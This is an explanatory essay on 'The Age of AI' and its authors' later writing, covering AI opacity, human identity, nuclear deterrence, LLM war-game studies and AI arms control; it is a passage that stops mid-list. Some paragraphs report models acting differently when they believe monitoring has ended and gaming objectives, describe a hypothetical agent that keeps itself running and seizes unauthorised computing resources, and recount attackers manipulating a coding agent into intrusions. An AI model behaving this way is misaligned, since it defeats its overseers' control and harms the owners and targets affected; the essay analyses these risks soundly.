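# "The Age of AI" by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher: its account of knowledge, security and world order

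## How the book came about, and what it says about knowledge and human identity

*The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*, published in November 2021, is about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects knowledge, relations between states and people's idea of themselves. It has three authors. Henry Kissinger was US national security adviser from 1969 to 1975 and secretary of state from 1973 to 1977. Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then chaired Google and its parent company Alphabet until 2017. Daniel Huttenlocher is a computer scientist and the first dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

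The book has seven chapters: "Where We Are", "How We Got Here", "From Turing to Today—and Beyond", "Global Network Platforms", "Security and World Order", "AI and Human Identity" and "AI and the Future". It uses "network platform" to mean a digital service, such as a search engine or social network, that grows more valuable as more people use it. The historical part runs from Enlightenment philosophy to the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Frank Rosenblatt, according to Publishers Weekly's review, *The Age of A.I.* The psychologist Kumar described the book in a review as one for people who know little about AI. The book's central claim is that AI now discovers things about the world in ways people cannot follow, and that this makes it less certain what people can claim to know and how safely rival states can deal with one another.

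### From a conference talk to a book

Kissinger became interested in AI at a conference session he nearly skipped. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in The Atlantic of June 2018, he recalled a speaker describing a program that had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge international champions. The date of the talk is uncertain: Kissinger placed it three years before the essay, in 2015, but TIME's 2021 interview *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* places it at the 2016 Bilderberg conference, a private annual meeting of European and North American leaders, and credits Schmidt with persuading him to attend. The program was AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Bilderberg met three months later, so 2015 fits Kissinger's story better, unless he meant AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke Jie.

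Kissinger already distrusted Google. He told TIME that he thought it extremely dangerous for one company to supply information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible. Schmidt invited him to meet the company's engineers, but this did not remove his fear. Schmidt then set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. Huttenlocher joined at the end of that period because the other two wanted someone technically competent to help write down the discussions. The three then met every Sunday afternoon for a year.

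The 2018 essay contains most of the book's philosophical argument in a few pages. Kissinger compared AI with the printing press, which had allowed reason to displace religious doctrine as the main source of knowledge, and set out three worries:

- AI may produce unintended results, because it lacks the context that gives an instruction its meaning. His example was Tay, a chatbot that its makers meant to be friendly and that turned racist.
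- AI may achieve the intended result and change human values on the way. People played Go partly to learn strategies they could apply elsewhere in life; a program plays only to win, and people who copy it may come to treat the game the same way.
- AI may reach correct conclusions that nobody can explain. Kissinger called this the most difficult and most important question, and asked what becomes of human consciousness in societies that can no longer interpret the world they live in.

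He ended by asking for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. A year later the three authors published *The Metamorphosis*, also in The Atlantic, which moved the discussion towards military strategy and children who grow up with digital companions. They used the word "intelligence" more carefully there, writing that AI has no independently developed intent or goals. They likened it to the oracle at Delphi, which gave cryptic messages and left people to interpret them.

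### The argument about knowledge

Most of the systems discussed in *The Age of AI* come from machine learning, in which developers adjust software to data or to the results of trial and error instead of writing out its rules. The book starts its argument from the point that such a program learns without the concepts people use in the same field. It arrives at an answer that turns out to be correct, but neither its makers nor its users can say how, a condition known as opacity. People must then either act on an answer they cannot follow or give up its benefit. Kissinger described the novelty to TIME as "a conclusion which is correct. But you don't know why."

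In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher rely on two examples: a program that won at chess with moves no grandmaster had thought of, and one that found a new antibiotic.

The chess program is AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and no other knowledge of the game. Its neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters θ, takes a position and returns a probability **p** for each move and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). A search procedure uses both to explore continuations and returns better move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides of a game this way, records the actual result z, and adjusts θ to reduce

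(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² shrinks as the network predicts results more accurately, and −**π**ᵀ log **p** shrinks as its initial move probabilities approach those produced by the search. The term c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small. The formula has no term for king safety, pawn structure or any other idea from chess teaching. Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, relied on such features, which human experts had designed and tuned over years.

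AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. So a program can indeed surpass its predecessors without starting from human concepts. But AlphaZero's chess was less alien than *The Age of AI* suggests. Silver and colleagues found that it had discovered for itself all twelve of the openings most popular among human players, and had played them frequently in training.

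The antibiotic fits the argument less well. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and found 120 that stopped it growing. They trained a neural network to predict this effect from a molecule's structure, then ran it on a library of 6,111 compounds already studied as possible drugs. In the laboratory, 51 of the 99 new compounds it ranked highest worked, compared with two of the 63 it ranked lowest. The team then chose among the 51 by their own criteria: a compound had to be at a suitable stage of development, unlike the molecules in the training set, and low in predicted toxicity. One compound met all three, a candidate diabetes drug that the network had ranked 89th and that the team renamed halicin.

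*The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a Wall Street Journal essay that accompanied the book's launch, attributed halicin to an AI that modelled "millions of compounds in days". But halicin came from the library of 6,111 compounds. The team also screened a second collection of more than 107 million molecules, which yielded eight other antibacterial compounds. More importantly, the researchers received a shortlist on which almost half the entries were wrong and tested it on bacteria in a dish, rather than receiving a correct answer and having to decide whether to trust it.

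### How opaque are these systems?

Even when a discovery cannot be explained at first, people may be able to find the reasons later. Why the network gave halicin a high score is a separate question from why the molecule kills bacteria. The network had no information about mechanisms, so Stokes and colleagues ran experiments to find out how halicin does so. They found that it breaks down the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which is part of the energy store that powers the cell. A doctor who prescribed halicin would know more about how it works than the network represented.

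The scoring has also become easier to explain. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a recent review, contrasts the "black-box" discovery of halicin with later work by Wong and colleagues, who searched for the fragments of a molecule that account for its predicted activity, which a chemist can inspect and reason about. They measured 39,312 compounds for antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells, made predictions for about 12 million more, and found a new structural class that works in mice against drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. But deep learning in the field still often lacks transparency about chemical mechanisms, according to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*.

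Kissinger asked in the 2018 Atlantic essay whether AlphaGo's unprecedented moves lay beyond the human brain, or whether people could learn them from a new master. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested much the same question more directly, using AlphaZero's chess. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and searched for directions that lead to a plan of several moves. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples, and only if the patterns in AlphaZero's own games described it better than the patterns in human games did. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and solved a new set.

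All four players improved, from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. But each faced only 12 or 16 puzzles at a stage, so the gains were five, three, two and one more correct answers. No comparison group took the second set without the lesson, the two sets may have differed in difficulty, and an answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

The players' comments are perhaps better evidence than the scores. In one position a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop a square further, provoked a pawn advance that weakened the black king, and then retreated. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained in ordinary chess language why the advanced pawn was a target. A human was giving the reason for lines of play the program had found, which is close to the division of labour the authors had in mind with their oracle.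 But it took a research team and some of the world's best players to do this for a handful of concepts in a board game, so the method is still some way from being a general remedy.

In a 2026 talk, of which MIT hosts a transcript, Huttenlocher said that he would change "very little" in the book and that most of what AI does remains "relatively uninterpretable". As an example, he said senior engineers had told him that when AI-written code contains a subtle bug, they throw the code out and have a person write it from scratch. Debugging depends on reconstructing what the author was thinking, and AI-written code has no such thinking behind it.

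### Knowing that and understanding why

In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023), Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that ChatGPT opens a gap between human knowledge and human understanding. There was already a purer example in mathematics. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. To prove that limit, their program divided the possible colourings into many cases and ruled out each one. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

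The answer is therefore settled, and anyone may rely on it without a person having followed the argument. Nobody could read the 200-terabyte proof in a lifetime, and even a reader who did would find one dead end after another, with no explanation of why the colouring fails at 7,825 in particular.

AlphaZero gives no reasons for its chess moves, so people can judge them only by the results of its games. The colouring proof presents a different problem, because its reasons are all valid and open to inspection, but there are too many for any reader to take in. Checking the proof is enough to justify trusting it, but doesn't help anyone understand why the result is true. Mathematicians usually want a proof to give them the idea that makes the result unsurprising, and here they have to extract that idea separately, which can be slow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours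 are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of regions. Two decades later another team cut the number to 633, which still required a computer to check.

These cases make the authors' final step, the choice between deferring to AI and refusing it, look weaker. They wanted to avoid that choice themselves, and their 2021 Wall Street Journal essay called for a middle course in which people shape AI with human values. The cases suggest a more practical middle course, which is to check the AI's answer by a means that doesn't depend on the system that produced it, such as a test on bacteria in a dish or a proof checker. The dilemma remains where no such check exists or where it would come too late, as with a parole decision, a diplomatic forecast or a warning of attack.

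### Has the Enlightenment ended?

The philosopher Yuk Hui objected to this historical framing. Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, answered Kissinger's 2018 essay by stating that the Enlightenment has not ended. Modern technology spread Enlightenment thought across the world, often through colonial conquest, and in Hui's view technology has since become a philosophy itself. AI continues that process. Hui noted that Kissinger wanted computer scientists to study philosophy but didn't say which philosophy. He also asked why a lament for human reason should end with a call to make AI a national priority.

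Kissinger and Hui mean different things by "the Enlightenment". For Kissinger it was the period when people used reason to explain the world to themselves, which opaque systems directly threaten. For Hui it is the worldwide spread of one form of technical rationality, and a system that optimises without explaining fits that definition. The evidence gives Hui some support even on Kissinger's definition, because people used Enlightenment methods to decide whether to accept the machines' results, testing halicin by experiment and the colouring proof by deduction.

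As an alternative, Hui proposed "technodiversity", in which technology develops out of several traditions, each with its own idea of the place of humans in the cosmos, rather than in a single race along a Western timeline. Hui pointed out that acceleration in physics can mean a change of direction as well as a gain in speed. The essay gives no example of an AI system built this way, and Hui conceded that most of the idea has yet to be thought through. But the essay does expose an assumption throughout *The Age of AI* that the technology has one path and that societies can only choose how to adapt to it.

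### What the authors expected for human identity

If people think reason sets them apart, a machine that reasons better than they do in some field affects how they see themselves. The book's projections here are more about how people will live with such machines than about what the machines can do.

One concern is that people will delegate judgement to AI. Schmidt told TIME that the flood of information will force everyone to use an AI assistant to pick out what matters, and that people will then depend on it without knowing who controls it or what its prejudices are. In the 2019 Atlantic essay, the authors feared "diminished inquisitiveness" as people hand over more of the search for knowledge. They also thought digital companions might replace parents, friends and teachers in many parts of the world as children's main source of interaction and knowledge, from early childhood onward. People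 would feel emotions towards these companions that the companions could not return. The book also expects that some people will refuse AI altogether.

The authors had only everyday observations as evidence. In The Atlantic they pointed to elderly people who treated voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa as friends, and to owners who named their robot vacuum cleaners and credited them with intentions. They thought such companions might spread further in Japan than in the West, because Japan's population is ageing and Shinto ascribes spirits to inanimate objects.

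By the time of the book, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were framing the issue as questions. In The Wall Street Journal, they asked how regarding an AI assistant as a friend would affect a child's relationships with other children, and whether relatives should visit a nursing-home resident less often once an AI keeps her company. Their observations make it plausible that people grow attached to machines, but the two essays offer no evidence on whether the machines then replace other people.

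Huttenlocher now puts more emphasis on human reason than he did in 2021, when he, Kissinger and Schmidt wrote in a Wall Street Journal essay that AI was "obviating the primacy of human reason". In his 2026 talk at MIT, he said that human reason matters more now than ever. He described teams of six good engineers doing in weeks what might have taken fifty people months or a year, and attributed the gain to pairing experienced people with the tools. In this account, reason remains important because someone has to set the objective and judge the result.

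### From understanding AI to controlling it

Kissinger wrote his last book, *Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer of Microsoft. Kissinger died in November 2023, aged 100, and his co-authors finished the manuscript at his request (The Washington Times, 2024). The book appeared in November 2024.

*The Age of AI* mostly asked how people should live with answers they do not understand, while *Genesis* asks whether people will still make the decisions. Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, lists the questions it raises: whether humans would forfeit control over the economy, politics and the choice between war and peace, and whether AI would even leave them the option. The authors gave humanity a decade "at most" to get things right. The old choice between deferring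 to AI and refusing it also becomes harder. Kirkus Reviews, in *Genesis* (2024), describes a machine that always chooses correctly, and says that citizens may object to surrendering their free will to it while autocrats may welcome it.

According to The Washington Times, *Genesis* also suggests that humans might need to engineer themselves biologically to avoid becoming inferior to advanced machines or falling victim to them. *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, quotes the book's question, "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?", and its mention of possible extinction. The reviewer found the risks mostly real but the treatment so frustratingly vague that it was hard to tell whether the authors thought extinction worse than the end of democracy.

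In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, a TIME essay of November 2025, Schmidt named three developments since the autumn of 2024 that could together undermine human control: reasoning models, agents and open-weight models. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well and can therefore also teach a model to game its objectives. Schmidt cited research in which models behaved differently when they inferred that monitoring had ended. Agents carry out plans on their own by operating websites and other software. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, which puts both abilities beyond the control of the companies that made the models.

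He illustrated the combination with a business owner who leaves an agent running overnight to optimise a supply chain. The agent works out that it needs to keep running and needs more computing power, and by morning it has taken far more company resources than the owner authorised. It needs only a goal, the ability to plan and access to the means to do this, without malice or the independent intent that the three authors said in 2019 AI did not have. Opacity still matters, but now because an owner who cannot follow the agent's reasoning learns of the overreach only after it has happened.

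Schmidt drew a comparison with the early nuclear age, when the great powers agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium. He wrote that no equivalent mechanism exists for the spread of AI.

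## Why the authors compare AI with nuclear weapons

Kissinger became known in the 1950s for writing about nuclear strategy, and the security chapter of *The Age of AI* compares AI with nuclear weapons. He, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argue that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war partly because of conditions that AI removes.

### How deterrence worked in the Cold War

Deterrence prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. If G is what the attacker hopes to gain, L is the damage it would suffer in retaliation, and p is the probability that retaliation comes, then an attack looks worthwhile only if

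G > p × L

Nuclear weapons made L so large that even a modest p outweighed almost any gain. But a threat works only on leaders who can roughly estimate these quantities, and Cold War leaders had three advantages in doing so:

- **They could count the weapons.** Satellites observed missile silos, submarine construction and missile tests, so each side had a fair idea of L.
- **They knew who owned them.** Few states had nuclear missiles, and a missile's path showed where it came from. An attacker could not expect to stay anonymous, which kept p high.
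- **They usually had time to decide.** A missile took about half an hour to cross between the superpowers, and the crises that might have led to a launch lasted days or weeks.

Both sides also kept missile submarines hidden at sea, where a surprise attack could not destroy them. This "second-strike capability" meant that firing first would not prevent retaliation, so neither side had to fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

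### What AI takes away

Nuclear technology "was large and could be counted", Kissinger said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021). AI capabilities are mostly software, and inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that a determined owner could easily disguise the code's purpose. States also have a reason to hide their capabilities. An essay for the Hoover Institution on Kissinger's reasoning explains that a nuclear weapon is just as dangerous after rivals learn of it, whereas a cyber weapon is close to useless once its target knows how it works.

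Ownership becomes uncertain too. Nathan Gardels's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* contrasts the troops, ships and silos of the past with cyberattacks launched from addresses that nobody can trace or that a government can disown. A victim that does not know whom to punish cannot threaten convincingly, so p falls.

Even a state that knew exactly what AI weapons its rival had might not know how powerful they were. "At what point does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?" the book asks. Having twice as many warheads is at least a rough measure of advantage, but nobody can say how much better one targeting program is than another until the two meet in combat. According to passages quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, a state may not know how powerful its own AI weapon is or what it will do in a given situation. The book also points out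 that traditional strategy assumes a human opponent who responds to signals and feints in recognisable ways, which an AI pilot may not do.

The authors worry most about losing time to decide how to respond. Kissinger described to TIME a "vicious circle" in which an attack may come faster than a person can analyse it, so each side has an incentive to automate its response. But an automated system may respond in a way its owner would not have chosen. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt was most concerned about launch on warning, in which a state fires when its sensors indicate an attack, before anything has hit it.

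In November 1979 an operational US warning computer falsely showed a Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI relying on the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a malfunction. The Diplomatic Courier review of *The Age of AI* asks whether anyone would be able to make that judgement in future.

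But uncertainty can also deter a state from attacking, because if it cannot measure its rival's hidden capabilities, L could be larger than it looks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. As long as submarines can hide, an advantage in software does not make a nuclear first strike safe. The book's argument is therefore more convincing for conflicts that begin below the nuclear level, unless AI combined with better sensors makes submarines easy to find.

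### A crisis like 1914

Kissinger told TIME that the powers of 1914 had planned their mobilisations so finely that, once they began, no country could stop without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could assemble its army, so every day of Russian mobilisation reduced the plan's chances of success. On 1 August the Kaiser asked to send the army only east, and his chief of staff told him that the deployment could not be improvised. Fortune (2023) reported that Kissinger was still comparing the rivalry between the United States and China to the years before that war.

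A crisis between two states with automated forces might go as follows:

1. During a territorial dispute, state A loses contact with several satellites. The cause could be a fault, a third party or state B.
2. A's commanders expect B's systems to act within seconds. They authorise their own software to strike B's satellites without asking first if it detects an attack.
3. B notices that A is on higher alert but cannot see what A's software will do, so it loosens the controls on its own.
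4. Another of A's satellites fails. A's software classifies this as an attack and picks a target, perhaps not the one its commanders had in mind. Kissinger warned that a weapon sent against one target might decide that something else fits the criteria better.
5. B loses satellites that also serve its nuclear forces. Its leaders think a larger attack has begun.
6. Both governments want to stop, but whichever turns off its systems first is exposed to the other's.

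The attack on satellites comes from a scenario in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, in which AI adds to nuclear risk even though neither state has connected it to nuclear command. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could keep that promise through all six steps, and a president could still have only minutes to interpret an attack that nobody ordered. The decision in step 2 matters most, but it looks like a sensible precaution when A's commanders make it.

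Paul Scharre, a former US soldier and Pentagon analyst who writes about autonomous weapons, calls such a conflict a "flash war", after the sudden stock-market crashes that trading programs can cause. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that militaries do not necessarily want to remove people from these decisions, but that competition may push them to.

### Language models in simulated crises

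Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher could only speculate about how AI would behave in a crisis. Researchers have since run experiments with language models, but these test the models' choices, not the speed of automated weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side announced its intention publicly but chose its action privately, so it could bluff. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

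Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The opponent de-escalated after a nuclear move in only a quarter of 268 cases. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse.

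GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. A deadline in Payne's game makes a losing position final, which gives the loser a reason to gamble. It does not give the model less time to think, so the result is not good evidence for the authors' fear about lost decision time. The situation is closer to Germany's in 1914 than to a machine acting too fast for its operators. Payne also notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. Some of the aggression may come from the roles, since the game gave one of the two states a risk-tolerant leadership.

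In a much larger test, models chose nuclear options less often. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They asked eight models every version five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. Each question was asked separately, with a fixed list of options and no opponent to react. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Almost all of these choices were threats, and the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

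The models' inconsistency matters more for deterrence than their average aggression. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed between runs. Seven of the eight models were also most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea. A government that relied on such a model could not be sure of getting the same advice twice, and its rival would find that advice even harder to predict. This gives some support to the book's claim that owners may not know what their own systems will do.

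### Dual-use, easily spread and destructive

The book also claims that AI is the first technology that is dual-use (it has both civilian and military uses), spreads easily and can be highly destructive. The authors contrast it with nuclear technology, railways and hunting rifles, each of which lacks at least one of these properties.

| Technology | Dual-use | Easily spread | Highly destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
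| Railways | Yes | Yes | No, they carry armies but do no damage themselves |
| Hunting rifles | Yes | Yes | No, the damage is too small to matter strategically |
| Nuclear technology | Yes | No, it needs rare materials and large plants | Yes |
| AI | Yes | Yes, users can copy software almost for free | Potentially |

The claim that AI is the first technology to combine these traits is debatable. Genetic engineering also has civilian and military uses, is becoming cheaper, and could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. How easily AI spreads also depends on whether that means making a model or copying one.

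Making the most capable models is difficult. In a 2024 conversation with the Carnegie Council, Scharre compared advanced chips to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Developers need tens of thousands of these chips to train a leading model. One company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes them in Taiwan, using technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Governments that control the chips can therefore restrict the most powerful systems while leaving most everyday uses of AI alone, which makes AI more like nuclear technology on this point than the table suggests.

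The resemblance ends when a developer releases the trained model. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, but a single expensive training run can produce any number of copies of a model. Schmidt gives the example of R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Chip controls may delay similar models, but they cannot withdraw one that is already public. Running many copies at once still takes a lot of computing power, so access to chips still limits how much a user can do with a model.

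Schmidt also cites an attack reported in November 2025 by Anthropic, a company in which he has invested. The attackers manipulated Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into infiltrating dozens of targets with little human involvement. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The case supports the authors' concern by showing that AI can already carry out much of an attack, but the damage was far from nuclear in scale. Anthropic could intervene because the attackers were using its service. No AI company would have been monitoring them if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

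### Network platforms and rival blocs

Deterrence also requires each side to understand how the other sees the world, and the authors expected this to become harder. They thought network platforms would come to reflect the values of the societies that built them, and that AI would increasingly determine what people see on those platforms. An industry founded on communication might end up "uniting blocs of users in separate realities", and exchange between the blocs might become steadily more difficult.

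Politics would reinforce the division. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that no country will accept another's monopoly in a major technology, so rival powers will build their own. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE have built telecommunications networks in Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Europe, while the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

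But some technology and rules still cross these lines. Scharre noted that the European Union's privacy law became a standard that multinational companies follow well beyond Europe, and people in the United States can download DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model. The evidence for rival infrastructure is therefore better than the evidence for separate realities. The second claim is about what people believe, and control of a country's cables and chips does not show that its citizens have stopped understanding foreigners.

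### Scharre's objections to "arms race" and "deterrence"

Scharre finds the nuclear comparison useful for some purposes. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons while making civilian nuclear energy more widely available, and he thinks this is a good reason to try something similar with AI. He objects to calling the present competition an arms race. He said in 2024 that AI accounts for about 1 per cent of US military spending by the best independent estimates, which he described as "not even a priority".

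Most of the competition is commercial. Scharre said that the US Defense Department's share of the world's research and development spending had fallen from 36 per cent in 1960 to 3 per cent. During the Cold War governments owned the weapons they bargained over, but private companies now develop the leading AI systems, and armed forces must find ways to adopt them. A government could promise restraint over its own arsenal and still have little influence over how the technology develops.

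Anja Kaspersen, who interviewed Scharre, said his earlier book *Army of None* dealt partly with the limits of classical deterrence. His idea of a flash war, which begins when two automated systems react to each other, illustrates one such limit. Deterrence influences a leader who is deciding whether to attack, so it offers little protection against a war that starts this way. Scharre also doubts that peacetime restraint will survive a shock. After the First World War many people deplored unrestricted submarine warfare, yet the United States adopted it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

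### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt has acknowledged the gap. Patricia Jaworek reported that he said at a Nuclear Threat Initiative event that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". He was less worried about AI in existing nuclear systems because they still relied on floppy disks and were hard to hack, though he expected modernisation to change that.

Schmidt proposed an answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), written with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that built it first might dominate the others or lose control of it, so its rivals would want to stop the project. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt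 and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The threat of nuclear retaliation raises L, the damage an attacker expects to suffer, whereas MAIM mainly reduces G, because a state gains nothing from a project that its rivals will wreck. MAIM also restores some of the visibility that software lacks, since satellites can see a large data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this standoff already exists because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that governments should make it more stable.

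*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that this kind of deterrence could prevent a race but argues that it may not stay stable. If developers learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat is a missile strike. A rival would then have to accept defeat or risk a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree in advance on what each step of escalation means and build data centres far from cities. These measures would make a strike less deadly and less likely to come as a surprise, but they would not restore milder options such as hacking.

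It may also be hard to tell when a bid for dominance has begun, because a project to build superintelligence, unlike a missile launch, may look like ordinary commercial research until late in its development. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on espionage and on inspections by AI systems that could answer agreed questions without revealing other secrets. States would have to trust the inspecting system and give it access to the relevant code. Without that trust and access, a government that expects to lose its ability to sabotage a rival has a reason to strike early, much as Germany did while Russia was still mobilising.

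## The proposals for AI arms control, and what governments have done

A government that relies on sabotage for its safety must keep deciding whether to strike before it loses the chance. Rivals can remove some of that pressure through arms control, in which they accept limits on weapons or their use because the limits make both safer. They can still compete in everything else, and they don't have to trust each other if they have verification, a way for each to check that the other keeps the agreement.

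### How arms control began

In Kissinger's account, the idea of arms control grew out of meetings of professors early in the nuclear age, when governments had the bomb but no settled view of what to do with it. Kissinger was then teaching at Harvard and belonged to the same academic circle as Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. Their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) gave the term its standard definition, as cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. This definition covers a telephone line between two capitals as well as a cut in warheads.

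Kissinger wrote the Foreign Affairs essay *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense. They recall that in 1946 the United States proposed to hand its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, which would be the only body allowed to own any. The Soviet Union refused and had its own bomb three years later. The agreements that followed were much narrower. The two powers informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, limited missile defences and missile launchers in 1972, and reduced their missiles in later treaties.

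These limits mostly covered what each side could observe. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test because its fallout drifts across borders. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles counted launchers because satellites could detect silos but not the number of warheads on each missile. When a 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, each side had to let the other's inspectors into its bases.

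A small calculation shows why this matters. Let B be what a state gains from cheating that nobody notices, C what it loses if its rival finds out in time to respond, and d the probability that the rival does. Cheating pays if

(1 − d) × B > d × C

For a missile silo, satellites put d, the chance of detecting a violation, close to 1, so even a mild penalty was enough to discourage cheating. If d is only 0.1, the penalty has to be more than nine times what the cheater stood to gain. A low d also hurts honest governments, because they cannot prove that they are complying, and a rival may cheat for fear of being the only one that complies.

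### What the book asks states to do

The security chapter of *The Age of AI* sets governments several tasks:

- **Regular talks.** Leaders of rival states should speak often about the kinds of war they do not want to fight, as Cold War leaders did.
- **Comparing doctrines.** The leading AI powers should define when and how they would use cyber and AI weapons, and look for points where their rules match those of their rivals. They need not publish everything.
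- **Reviewing nuclear command systems.** Each nuclear state should check its own command and early-warning systems for weaknesses to cyberattack and for ways in which an accidental or unauthorised launch could happen.
- **Lengthening decision time.** Governments should agree on methods that give leaders more time to think in a crisis.
- **Human responsibility.** People should bear the final responsibility for using advanced weapons.
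- **Limiting the spread of military AI.** The major AI powers should consider how to stop more states and groups from acquiring it.

In the last task, the book asks the major powers only to consider whether to mount a non-proliferation effort backed by diplomacy and the threat of force. It leaves open which weapons would justify such an effort, who is likely to misuse them and who would enforce the limit. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote in 2025, comes closer to an answer by treating sabotage, and in the extreme case bombing, as something states would do anyway.

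Much of the list comes from nuclear policy. In 2007, long before AI was part of the argument, Kissinger joined George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn, three other veterans of US security policy, in calling for changes to nuclear forces that would increase warning time. The list sets no deadline, names no forum and bans no system, and the journalist Kevin Roose criticised this vagueness in a review. Several of the tasks are still practical, because they need little or no verification. A state that fixes a fault in its own early-warning system is safer whatever its rival does, and talks can be useful even when each side suspects the other of lying. Limits on military AI would need far more verification, because a state that kept them would be worse off if its rival did not.

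### Kissinger and Allison's sequence

Kissinger and Allison's essay appeared in October 2023, about six weeks before Kissinger died. It accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembles them. Besides being privately developed and hard to count, AI spreads too fast for negotiations that take decades. But only the United States and China could then train the most advanced models, and Kissinger and Allison thought this gave the two governments a short period in which to act. They proposed the following steps, starting at home:

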